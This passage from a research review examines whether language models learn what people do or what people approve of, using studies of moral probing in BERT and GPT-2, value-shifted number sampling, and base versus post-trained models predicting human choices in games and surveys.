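Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was, so their average ratings measure the injunctive norm. A model that predicts these averages to within a point has learned a good deal about that norm, at least for ordinary conduct in the United States. This is strong evidence against the view that language models learn only what people usually do. It doesn't show whether models would follow the norm themselves, since they only predicted ratings.

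It is less clear whether the models distinguish approval from frequency, because nobody asked participants how common each behaviour was. Few people fight at job interviews and nearly everyone would disapprove of it, so a model could predict that scenario's rating correctly from either fact. If ratings of frequency and appropriateness had a correlation of 0.9, predictions based on frequency alone could reach an R² of 0.81, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4. The real correlation may be much lower. Human ratings of frequency would settle this, especially for scenarios such as fiddling with a phone in class (common but disliked) or doing a jigsaw puzzle in the park (rare but harmless).

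Strimling and colleagues attribute the result to "statistical learning over linguistic data alone", but all four models had been through post-training, which may also have taught them something about what people approve of. The companies do not publish enough about post-training for outsiders to rule this out, and the study included no base models.

### Evidence from before post-training

The earliest evidence comes from BERT, a small model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words in books and Wikipedia. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of approval in the lists of numbers that BERT uses to represent sentences. They took verbs that earlier work had rated as very good, very bad or in between, and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?". They calculated the direction in which the numbers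 for these questions varied most, and used an action's position along that direction as its moral score.

The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. They also reflected context, since killing time scored 0.4 and killing people −1.0. Most of the online participants approved of eating meat, but it scored −0.6, about the same as stealing.

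BERT was never trained on labels for right or wrong, but the researchers did help it by using a version with extra training in comparing sentences. Their choice of verbs also mattered, because randomly chosen verbs produced a moderate correlation or none. Another test suggests that descriptive and injunctive norms were closely linked in the model. When BERT filled the gap in "[action] is a ___ behaviour", its top prediction for most neutral and positive actions was "common", which the researchers left out of their results as too general.

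Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used a more direct method that also works on models that predict the next word. They gave the model a phrase such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities of opposite endings:

score = log [ p("right") / p("wrong") ]

They averaged this over five pairs of endings. Without a country in the prompt, the scores of GPT-2, a base model from 2019, correlated at about 0.8 with the online ratings that Schramowski and colleagues had collected. Those ratings cover many easy cases, such as killing people. On 19 more contentious topics in 55 countries, from the World Values Survey, the correlation was only 0.21 for the largest version of GPT-2 that they tested. It was 0.41 for a version of GPT-3, but that model had already received some post-training, so only the GPT-2 results are evidence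 about pretraining alone.

Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2 further on sentences made from the survey answers, in the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". Its correlation with the survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83, and from 0.29 to 0.51 for topics left out of the training. The model was still trained to predict the next word and only the text had changed, which suggests that its weakness came at least partly from how seldom its original training text described what people in different countries approve of. The extra training also lowered its correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to about 0.71.

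Both studies are old, and BERT and GPT-2 were tiny by present standards. More recent work on base models mostly examines their internal representations rather than asking for ratings. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They looked for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), using breaches of mere convention as a control. All seven base models already represented all five concerns in ways that matched human labels on Reddit posts, though sometimes only slightly better than chance. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family.

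The distinctions also appear early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined a small OLMo 2 model at 37 points near the start of pretraining. A simple classifier could detect moral differences that depend on one word from the model's internal numbers after 1,000 training steps, and differences that depend on combining several words after about 5,000. Because single words can be enough to identify the right answer, the researchers also trained the classifier on some kinds of sentence and tested it on another. On the fully pretrained model it was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only which words occurred. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, likewise found that the relations between moral categories form early in pretraining.

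These experiments are about morality, but everyday behaviours such as waving to a friend are hardly moral matters. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga and Yu, 2026) found in 14 models that the components which change a moral answer matter just as much for judgments by other norms, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a model can represent the difference between cruelty and disloyalty without being able to say how acceptable Americans find either. None of these studies had a base model estimate average appropriateness. Strimling and colleagues' scenarios would suit such a test, because a base model could complete a sentence that reports the average rating. The evidence so far shows that pretraining teaches models a good deal about what people condemn, but not that pretraining is enough to reach GPT-4.5's accuracy.

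### Whose approval

An average rating also depends on who the raters are. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined which Americans the models' answers resemble. They used 400 rules of thumb about social and moral conduct, drawn from advice columns, online confessions and similar sources. A hundred US annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing among five bands from under 1% to over 90%. Eleven post-trained models answered the same question, and the researchers measured how many bands each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

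All 11 models were closest to people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income group. The income results therefore only partly support Galarnyk and colleagues' conclusion that models align with younger, wealthier adults. With only 100 annotators, some groups must also have been small. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal too. Adding descriptions of the five bands increased one small model's distance from the human answers from about 0.8 bands to about 2.5.

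The annotators agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, and the models agreed with each other slightly more than the annotators did. The annotators were estimating what other people think, unlike Strimling and colleagues' participants, so differences between groups may be differences in their beliefs about the public. A model could match young people's beliefs about what others approve of even if those beliefs are wrong.

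A single estimate also hides disagreement within a group. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave people and models scenarios in which a local custom, such as covering one's hair before going out in Afghanistan, conflicts with somebody's personal preference. The models could match the majority's choice, but the correlation between their answers and the spread of human answers was at most 0.24.

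The models' estimates are even weaker for other countries. In the comparison of 90 societies, the four models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey results did. The errors may also have a consistent direction. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. Ramezani and Xu had found a similar pattern in the older models, which underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find divorce and homosexuality, and overestimated how acceptable people in other countries find political violence and wife-beating. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text may associate political violence with those other countries so often that a model rates it as justified there. If so, the model's ratings reflect what people write about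 a country rather than what its people approve of. Another possible explanation is that the text contains outsiders' opinions of these countries, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

When a prompt names no society, models give answers that resemble their own estimates for the United States, but these answers are not especially close to what Americans actually think. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, the American survey ratings ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness to those answers, depending on the model.

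## Answers that fall between the average and the ideal

The appropriateness ratings tested how models answer questions about approval. Approval might also affect their answers to questions that are only about conduct, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day.

In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Bear and Knobe tested their idea that what people consider normal is a mix of the usual and the ideal. Participants read short descriptions of, for instance, six high-school teachers, and rated how average each one was, how ideal, and how good an example of a high-school teacher. Ratings of how good an example something was reflected both how average and how ideal it was rated.

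Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020) then studied which numbers occur to people, in *What Comes to Mind?*. They told 1,200 participants about an invented activity called flubbing and showed them 100 amounts of it, each with a health grade. When participants gave the first number of minutes that came to mind, it differed from their own estimate of the average if the best grades went to high amounts or to low ones. It did not differ significantly if the best grades went to amounts near the middle. The formula that fitted the answers best was

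P(x) ∝ f(x) · e^v(x)

Here f(x) is how often the amount x appeared, and v(x) is how good that amount is. If two amounts are equally common and one is better by one unit of value, the better one comes to mind about 2.7 times as often.

In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They asked each model for a single instance, called the number it gave a sample, and compared it with the average and the ideal that the same model reported. The first version of the paper, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), relied on GPT-4 and covered far fewer concepts.

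An ideal differs somewhat from an injunctive norm. Most people could name an ideal amount of sleep, but few disapprove of a neighbour who sleeps less. The two are much closer for lying, cheating on taxes and drunk driving.

### An invented hobby

With an invented activity, the researchers can set both the average and the ideal, because no model has read about it. Sivaprasad and colleagues named theirs "glubbing". Each prompt listed the glubbing hours of 100 people, which came from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 45, and put a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. (The first version gives the standard deviation as 10. The 100 values in one of the published prompts have a standard deviation of about 14, close to the 15 in the human experiment.)

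In one prompt, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible, and the highest numbers had the best grades. In another, long periods of glubbing carried serious health risks, and the lowest numbers had the best grades. The control prompt contained no medical advice, and numbers near the average had the best grades. GPT-4 then either reported the average or picked one number to represent glubbing hours, 100 times for each prompt.

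| Condition | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| More is better | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Less is better | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Control | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average accurately in every condition, but its samples shifted towards the better grades, by 1.8 hours when more was better and by 8.5 hours when less was better. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a similar pattern when the 100 values had two peaks instead of one. When they raised the mean in steps to 545, the samples rose with it and still shifted towards the ideal, though the size of the shift varied erratically between 1 and 44 hours.

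GPT-4 might have taken the medical advice as a hint to recommend a healthy number. The researchers therefore tried other wordings, including an instruction to make sure the sample followed the distribution. The samples still averaged 47.8 when more was better and 42.9 when less was better. Even with a warning against picking a number higher than the likely ones, the samples averaged 47.0, compared with a reported average of 44.5. These results make a misunderstanding less likely but don't rule it out.

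Llama-3-70b and GPT-3.5 behaved like GPT-4, but the effect was less regular in other models. Llama-2-7b shifted significantly towards the ideal only when less glubbing was better, and Mistral-7B did so only when more was better, by about nine hours. Mixtral 8x7B gave samples above the average in both conditions, so it moved away from the ideal when less was better. Sivaprasad and colleagues list that result as significant, but it counts against their theory.

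### Television, lies and parking tickets

For existing concepts, the researchers do not know what distribution or ideal a model has learned, so they have to ask. They request the average A, the ideal I and the sample S in separate conversations, and the first version combines them as

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The last factor is 1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. α is therefore positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing by the distance between average and ideal makes concepts with different units comparable:

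α̂ = α / |A − I|

α̂ is 0 when the sample is at the average and 1 when it is at the ideal. For daily hours of television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. The sample was therefore 0.11 from the average (α) in the direction of the ideal, which is 7% of the 1.51 between them (α̂ = 0.07). The first version prints 0.92 for this example, which is roughly the fraction of the distance that remained between the sample and the ideal. For weekly loads of laundry, the average was 2.06, the ideal 3.15 and the sample 4.1, so the sample overshot the ideal, with an α̂ of 1.87.

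The published version extends the test to 500 concepts in ten domains, from health and schooling to international relations. GPT-4 failed to answer for 10 of them and gave the same average and ideal for 46. Of the other 444 samples, 304 (68%) were on the ideal's side of the average. If samples were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of a result this lopsided would be around 5 in 10¹⁵. The researchers' online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), still overstates the result when it says the samples lean "overwhelmingly" towards the ideal, because nearly a third did not move that way. The test also gives a tiny shift the same weight as a large one.

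Sivaprasad and colleagues ran the same test on five Llama models before and after post-training. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal's side.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 72.6% | 77.7% |

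Every figure except the first is significantly above 50%. Four of the five base models therefore showed the shift without any ratings or example answers. Post-training added 3 to 11 percentage points, though it also changes the distribution of a model's answers in other ways. Within each family, the larger models showed the shift more often. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

If the shift is a pull towards ideals, most of it comes from pretraining. Sivaprasad and colleagues draw that conclusion in their results, but they leave the origin of the ideals open in their discussion of limitations. Advice is one plausible source, since much writing about hours of sleep or glasses of water recommends an amount. A model that learned from such text might give the recommended number when asked for the usual one. Nobody has tested this by counting recommendations in the training data.

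The shift could also arise without any ideals. Most drivers get no parking tickets in a given year and a few get several, so the average is higher than the number a typical driver gets. A model might answer the question about "a person" with the typical number, zero, which is also the ideal. Lies, swearing and lost tempers probably follow the same pattern. For such concepts, a model that had learned exactly what people do and nothing about what they should do could still produce a positive α. The single-peaked glubbing distribution avoids this problem because it is symmetrical, so its average and typical value are the same.

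### What a constant answer of 3 would score

The first version used 40 concepts from the human research and analysed the 36 for which GPT-4 gave consistent results. It reports that 24 of the 36 samples were on the ideal's side, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033. The two-sided value would be about 0.065. The prompt asked the model to be spontaneous and give the first number that came to mind, and added that there was no correct answer. Many of the samples look nothing like estimates of the quantity in question. The table compares some of them with people's samples from the 2020 study.

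| Concept | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample | People's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 1,859 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 | 350 |
| Times swearing in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 | 11.26 |
| Times checking a phone in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 | 16.57 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.32 |

GPT-4's averages for the 36 concepts range from 0.55 to 2,400, yet 25 of its samples are between 2 and 4. It apparently often defaulted to familiar numbers, whatever the topic.

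A program that always answered 3 would do better on this test than GPT-4 did. Recalculating α with 3 in place of every sample gives a positive value in 26 of the 36 rows, for a one-sided p-value of 0.006. This happens because of the choice of concepts. GPT-4's ideal is below its average for 30 of them, and in 24 of those the average is above 3, so 3 is on the same side of the average as the ideal. The same is true of coffee and laundry, whose averages are below 3 and whose ideals are above their averages. The constant answer gives a positive α in all 24 rows where GPT-4's sample did, and also for losing one's temper and miles walked.

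The first version's result is therefore no evidence that ideals influenced GPT-4. Only 16 of its 24 shifted samples fall between the average and the ideal, and in 13 of those the ideal is zero, so any number between zero and the average would have counted. People's samples are better evidence because they are on a realistic scale and are still shifted toward the ideal for 28 of 39 concepts.

The published version removes part of the problem. Its sampling question is how many hours of television a person watches in a day, with no request to be spontaneous. An appendix retains the older wording, "for a person to watch", which could be read as a request for advice. The 500 concepts also include many whose ideal is probably above the average, such as books read or money saved. For those concepts, a habit of giving low numbers would often count against the theory.

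However, a model that gave the same answer for every concept could still do well. If people visit a museum once a year on average and ideally would go five times, an answer of 3 counts as a shift towards the ideal. The paper lists the 500 concepts but not their averages, ideals or samples, so readers cannot use it to repeat the calculation. It also does not report separate results for concepts whose ideal is above the average and those whose ideal is below it. A real pull towards ideals should raise the samples in the first group and lower them in the second.

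The old samples also remain in the published version's appendices. In a run at temperature zero, where the model chooses its most probable answer, all 40 samples are between 2 and 4, and 30 are exactly 3. Sivaprasad and colleagues use the older data to argue that GPT-4's ideals do not match people's, because the α̂ values of GPT-4 and of people correlate at −0.02. But α̂ depends on the sample, and a nearly constant sample would hide any agreement. The ideals agree fairly well. For 30 of the 35 concepts in both tables, GPT-4 and the human participants placed the ideal on the same side of their own averages. GPT-4 was stricter, with an ideal of zero for 19 concepts, whereas people's average ideal was zero for only one. For example, people put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at about 14%.

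The glubbing result does not depend on any of this. A model that always gave the same number would give it in all three conditions, but GPT-4's samples averaged 46.72, 44.95 and 36.50 depending on the grades. They also followed the mean of the list when the researchers raised it into the hundreds. Because the researchers chose the distribution, they could check the reported averages against the true one. The experiment is good evidence that evaluative information in a prompt can change GPT-4's choice of a representative number, but weaker evidence about what the model learned in pretraining, since the prompt supplied the ideal.

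### Typical teachers and recovery times

Two more experiments used concepts that GPT-4 already knew. In one, Sivaprasad and colleagues repeated Bear and Knobe's rating task with eight concepts and six descriptions of each. A 25-year-old teacher who captivates her class and gets her students into good colleges scored 1 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.67 for being a good example of a high-school teacher. An uninspiring teacher who basically knows the material scored 4.5 for being average, 2 for being ideal and 3.83 as an example.

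The average and ideal ratings differed for 46 descriptions, and for 39 of these the score as an example fell on the ideal's side of the average. That score combines ratings for being a "good", a "paradigmatic" and a "prototypical" example, and the word "good" may itself invite praise. But with the "prototypical" rating alone, 31 descriptions shifted towards the ideal, 13 stayed at the average and 2 moved away from the ideal. This result is harder to dismiss than the samples near 3, and it parallels Bear and Knobe's finding in people. But it comes from a post-trained model, so it does not show what pretraining alone would produce.

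In the other experiment, GPT-4 played a doctor estimating recovery times in weeks from lists of symptoms. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from its own reported average in the direction of the ideal, which usually meant a faster recovery. Most of the shifts were of a week or less. Rounding down may explain some of them, because many of the averages ended in half a week and many of the estimates were whole numbers, as when 12.5 became 12. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn of a risk to patients, but that risk would arise only if the estimates were shorter than real recovery times. They did not compare the two, and GPT-4's own averages may also be wrong.

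## Predicting choices in games before and after post-training

In the Llama comparison, post-training moved more samples to the ideal's side of the average, but most of the base models already leaned that way. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, testing how well models predicted people's actual choices in games lasting several rounds. Across 120 pairs of a base model and its aligned counterpart, the base model nearly always predicted better. They conclude that post-training leads models to predict what people approve of instead of what they do. The evidence is strong that aligned models are worse at predicting what people do, but much weaker that they predict approved conduct instead.

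### The games and the predictions

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which usually loses value each round until they agree. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends products over 20 rounds and profits from every sale, even of bad products, so the buyer has to decide how much to trust the recommendations. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange prices for a single item, and either can leave to trade with someone else at no gain.

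The fourth group consists of two games that participants played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players do well only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules, the participant's role and everything that had happened before a decision, followed by an unfinished record of the decision. They calculated the model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the possible next words. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54, "reject" 0.36 and irrelevant words the other 0.10, its predicted probability of acceptance would be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. A model's score was the correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, coded as 1 for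 accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 otherwise.

| Games | Human decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games (the last two) | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The 235 comparisons are about half of the possible 480. The researchers excluded a pair from a group of games if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. Without these exclusions, the base models were ahead by 380 to 100, a less lopsided result that supports the same conclusion. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, treats the comparisons as independent, but they are not, because many of the models are closely related and 97 of the 235 comparisons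 involve Alibaba's Qwen models. However, the base models' advantage appeared across all 23 model families.

The base models predicted people's decisions better than the aligned models did, but still not well, and none reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. Many aligned models did very badly. In bargaining, for example, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.45 for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and −0.03 for the aligned version.

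The format of the prompts does not explain the difference. In the main comparison, each model received its usual format, which is plain text for base models and text with markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's for aligned models. When both received plain text, the base models still won 5.0 times as often as the aligned ones, and when both received the markers, the ratio was 5.3. Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 wordings of the prompt, ten of which produced enough usable predictions. Across those ten, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. In one wording, the researchers explicitly asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, in case aligned models were otherwise answering with what they would choose. The base models won that comparison by 105 to 3.

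People may play differently against a machine. In the first three groups of games, participants played against language models without knowing it. In the matrix games, the opponents used strategies derived from GPT-4, and the researchers who ran those games told participants that they might face a person or an artificial agent.

### Where aligned models predicted better

The aligned models did better when there was no history of play. This was the case in the first round of the longer games, in matrix games that people played only once, and in choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent.

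| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that people stay close to textbook predictions when they have nothing to react to, but depart from those predictions once they begin to reciprocate, retaliate and build reputations. The reversals also suggest that post-training did not make the models worse at everything.

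However, some of the reversals are weaker than they look from the counts. Of the three first-round results, only the one for bargaining is statistically significant. In bargaining and negotiation, acceptance ends the game, so all the later rounds come from games in which somebody had already refused an offer. This difference in the set of games may partly explain the change after the first round. Persuasion doesn't have this problem, because it continues for 20 rounds whatever the buyer does, and it shows a smaller change in the same direction.

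The one-shot result covers 2,416 computer-generated games of 12 types and about 93,000 human decisions, and the aligned models won more comparisons in every type. But in the paper's appendix, every model's correlation with people's choices in these games lies between about −0.13 and 0.16. By those figures, neither kind of model could predict people's choices in one-shot games, and every pair would have failed the 0.3 threshold. As published, these correlations are hard to reconcile with the 57 wins, which may come from a different calculation, perhaps one that averages over the two orders in which the models saw the options.

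The correlations for the lotteries are much higher. Each of the 1,001 problems offers a choice such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-training raised the correlation of the same Llama 3.1 model from 0.19 to 0.67. But in 12 of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model predicted better, usually with a correlation above 0.7. Post-training therefore seems to have helped most where the base model did badly. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may come from understanding the problem and following instructions.

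### Tilting the base model

Shapira and colleagues explain their results with a formula for how post-training changes probabilities. In one common method, a reward r(x) scores each possible response x by how much human raters would like it. Training then looks for the probabilities p that make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β Σₓ p(x) log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model's probabilities p₀, and β determines how heavily to penalise it. The solution is

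p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

This has the same form as the formula that Bear, Bensinger and colleagues fitted to the numbers that come to people's minds, with the base model's probability in place of frequency and the reward in place of value.

Suppose a player has just been cheated, and the base model gives a probability of 0.6 to retaliation and 0.4 to cooperation. Let the rewards be 0 for retaliation and 1 for cooperation, with β = 0.5. The exponential factors are 1 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.6 and 2.96. Dividing each by their total of 3.56 gives 0.17 for retaliation and 0.83 for cooperation. If people in this position retaliate 60% of the time, the base model was exactly right, and the tilted model wrongly predicts that most of them will cooperate.

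Tilting can also reduce variety without changing which action is most likely. If the base model had assigned a probability of 0.6 to cooperation and 0.4 to retaliation, the same rewards would change these to 0.92 and 0.08. The tilted model would still predict the most common choice correctly, but a researcher who used it to simulate 100 players would get about 8 who retaliate when there should be 40. Halving β to 0.25 would reduce the 8 to about one. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-training makes models' output less diverse, and suggest that this loss includes the retaliation and reciprocity of long games.

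*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models were more inclined to cooperate than people and more similar to one another, which would fit this account. But the study compared models with people, so it cannot show whether post-training was responsible.

The formula alone does not explain the main result. With two options, tilting adds the difference in rewards, divided by β, to the log odds of cooperating. If that difference is the same in every situation, the tilt raises every prediction but keeps them in the same order. For example, if the base model gave cooperation a probability of 0.2 in a second situation, the tilt would raise it to 0.65, still below the 0.83 in the first. A strong enough tilt would push all the predictions so close to 1 that they barely differed, but it would not reverse their order.

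A general preference for cooperative answers should therefore preserve much of a model's correlation with people's decisions, so a fall from 0.45 to −0.03 must have another explanation. The rewards may have varied between situations in a way that did not match people's choices, or post-training may have changed the models in ways the formula leaves out. Most of the aligned models had probably also learned from example answers, and the researchers did not measure any model's rewards.

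### Equilibrium and approval

Shapira and colleagues combine two senses of "normative" when they describe aligned models, socially approved and economically rational. Their explanation concerns approval, since it starts from raters who prefer cooperative, fair and appropriate responses. But their benchmark for the one-shot games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with this benchmark at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. The aligned model was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

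In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. Raters with the preferences that Shapira and colleagues describe would be unlikely to reward advice to defect, so in this game a prediction closer to equilibrium is further from the conduct they approve of. In other games, the selfish choice is also the considerate one. A single correlation across all 12 types of game therefore cannot show whether the aligned models favour selfish or considerate choices.

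It is also unclear whether people disapprove of what the participants did in the longer games, because nobody rated how acceptable the decisions were and the study therefore has no measure of the injunctive norm. Most onlookers would probably tell a buyer to stop trusting a seller who has recommended several bad products, and many would respect a player who turned down an insulting split. In the persuasion games, the base models won by 29 to 2 when the seller knew the quality of the products and could therefore lie about it, but only by 32 to 14 when the seller did not know. The researchers take this as a sign that base models better capture how people use strategic information, but it does not show that people would condemn the buyers' choices.

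Another result makes it less likely that the aligned models did worse just because they overestimated how cooperative people are. In one of the alternative prompts, the researchers told both models in a pair to play someone who maximises personal gain. This should have partly offset any trained preference for cooperation, but the base models still won by 100 to 6, almost the same as the 101 to 5 with the standard prompt. The scores themselves could not have revealed a uniform overestimate, because they are correlations, which don't change when every prediction is too high by the same amount.

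The study therefore shows a move away from observed conduct much more clearly than a move towards approved conduct. Researchers could test for the second by asking people to rate each option at each decision, then checking whether the aligned models' errors favour the higher-rated options.

All 120 pairs are open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the researchers had no access to base versions of closed commercial models. The largest has 72 billion parameters, and the base models' advantage did not shrink with size up to that point. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation grew from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Each decision had only two or three options, so the results may not extend to choices such as how much money to offer.

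### Predicting gambles

Other research also finds that models expect people to be more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which at least 15 people had chosen between two gambles. It defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of $12 or nothing is better than a certain $5, because it is worth $6 on average.

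Post-trained models predicted what a participant would choose, either answering immediately or reasoning step by step first. The table gives the correlations of the predictions with people's choices and with the rational benchmark.

| Model | People's choices, immediate answer | People's choices, after reasoning | Rational benchmark, immediate answer | Rational benchmark, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
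| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the benchmark. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it mostly worked out which gamble was better and predicted that people would take it. This improved its predictions somewhat, because people often do take the better gamble. But in a trial on 1,000 problems, reasoning also made repeated answers to the same problem identical, so each prediction was that either everyone or no one would take a given gamble, even where people were divided. With reasoning, the average squared error against people's choices rose for three of the four models in the table. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers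 were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

In a second experiment, models inferred what a person wanted from what that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences after reasoning correlated with people's at 0.97 across 47 cases. Earlier psychological research had found that people make such inferences as if others chose rationally, even though they do not always choose rationally themselves. The models may therefore have learned what people believe about how others behave better than they learned how people behave. Both the beliefs and the behavior count as descriptive norms under the definition used here, but they differ in this case.

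Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be one cause, since it removes mistakes from books and articles before a model learns from them. That would place the cause in pretraining. They tested no base models, so their results cannot show which stage is responsible. Their benchmark also has little to do with approval, because few people would blame anyone for taking a guaranteed $5.

Two other studies also find differences between post-trained models and people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that models' own choices generally fit expected utility, a theory of rational choice, and differ from people's. In the forecasting task of *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models overreacted to recent changes when conditions were stable, as people do, but less strongly.

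### Predicting survey answers

Survey answers measure lost variety more directly, because the real distribution of answers is known. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans or people living in the South. They took each prediction from the probabilities of the answer letters and calculated its Wasserstein distance from the group's real answers. This distance is zero when the two match, and otherwise depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to make them match.

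The researchers compared one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with its aligned version. They also trained both on the results of 3,229 other survey questions.

| Prediction | Distance on about 500 contentious questions | Distance on 133 questions from another survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Aligned model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
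| Base model after training on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Aligned model after training on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| A new sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The base model did barely better than a guess that gives every answer equal probability. The aligned model did much worse than that guess because it put most of its probability on a single letter, such as A. This is a severe loss of variety, but it reflects a preference for a letter rather than for what people approve of.

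Training on survey results removed most of the difference between the two models. The aligned model could therefore still represent a spread of opinion after post-training, though the extra training also taught both models new facts about opinion. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model only on each group's most common answer, its distance on the contentious questions was 0.163, barely better than before. When they trained it on the full distribution of answers, the distance was 0.106.

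Some survey questions are about approval, such as whether legal same-sex marriage is good or bad for society. If post-training had replaced knowledge of what people do with knowledge of what they approve of, the aligned model should have predicted answers to these questions better than the base model. Suh and colleagues did not report separate results for them, but the aligned model did so much worse on average that it seems unlikely to have done better on these questions.

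A model may also have learned more than the probabilities of its answer letters show. GPT-4.5, which is also post-trained, estimated the average appropriateness of everyday behaviours very accurately when Strimling and colleagues asked it for a number. Shapira and colleagues also took their predictions from word probabilities, so their aligned models might have done better if asked what percentage of players would accept an offer. But asking for a percentage does not always help, since Liu and colleagues also asked their models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and after reasoning the models still overestimated how rational people are.

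## Asking one model what people do and what they should do

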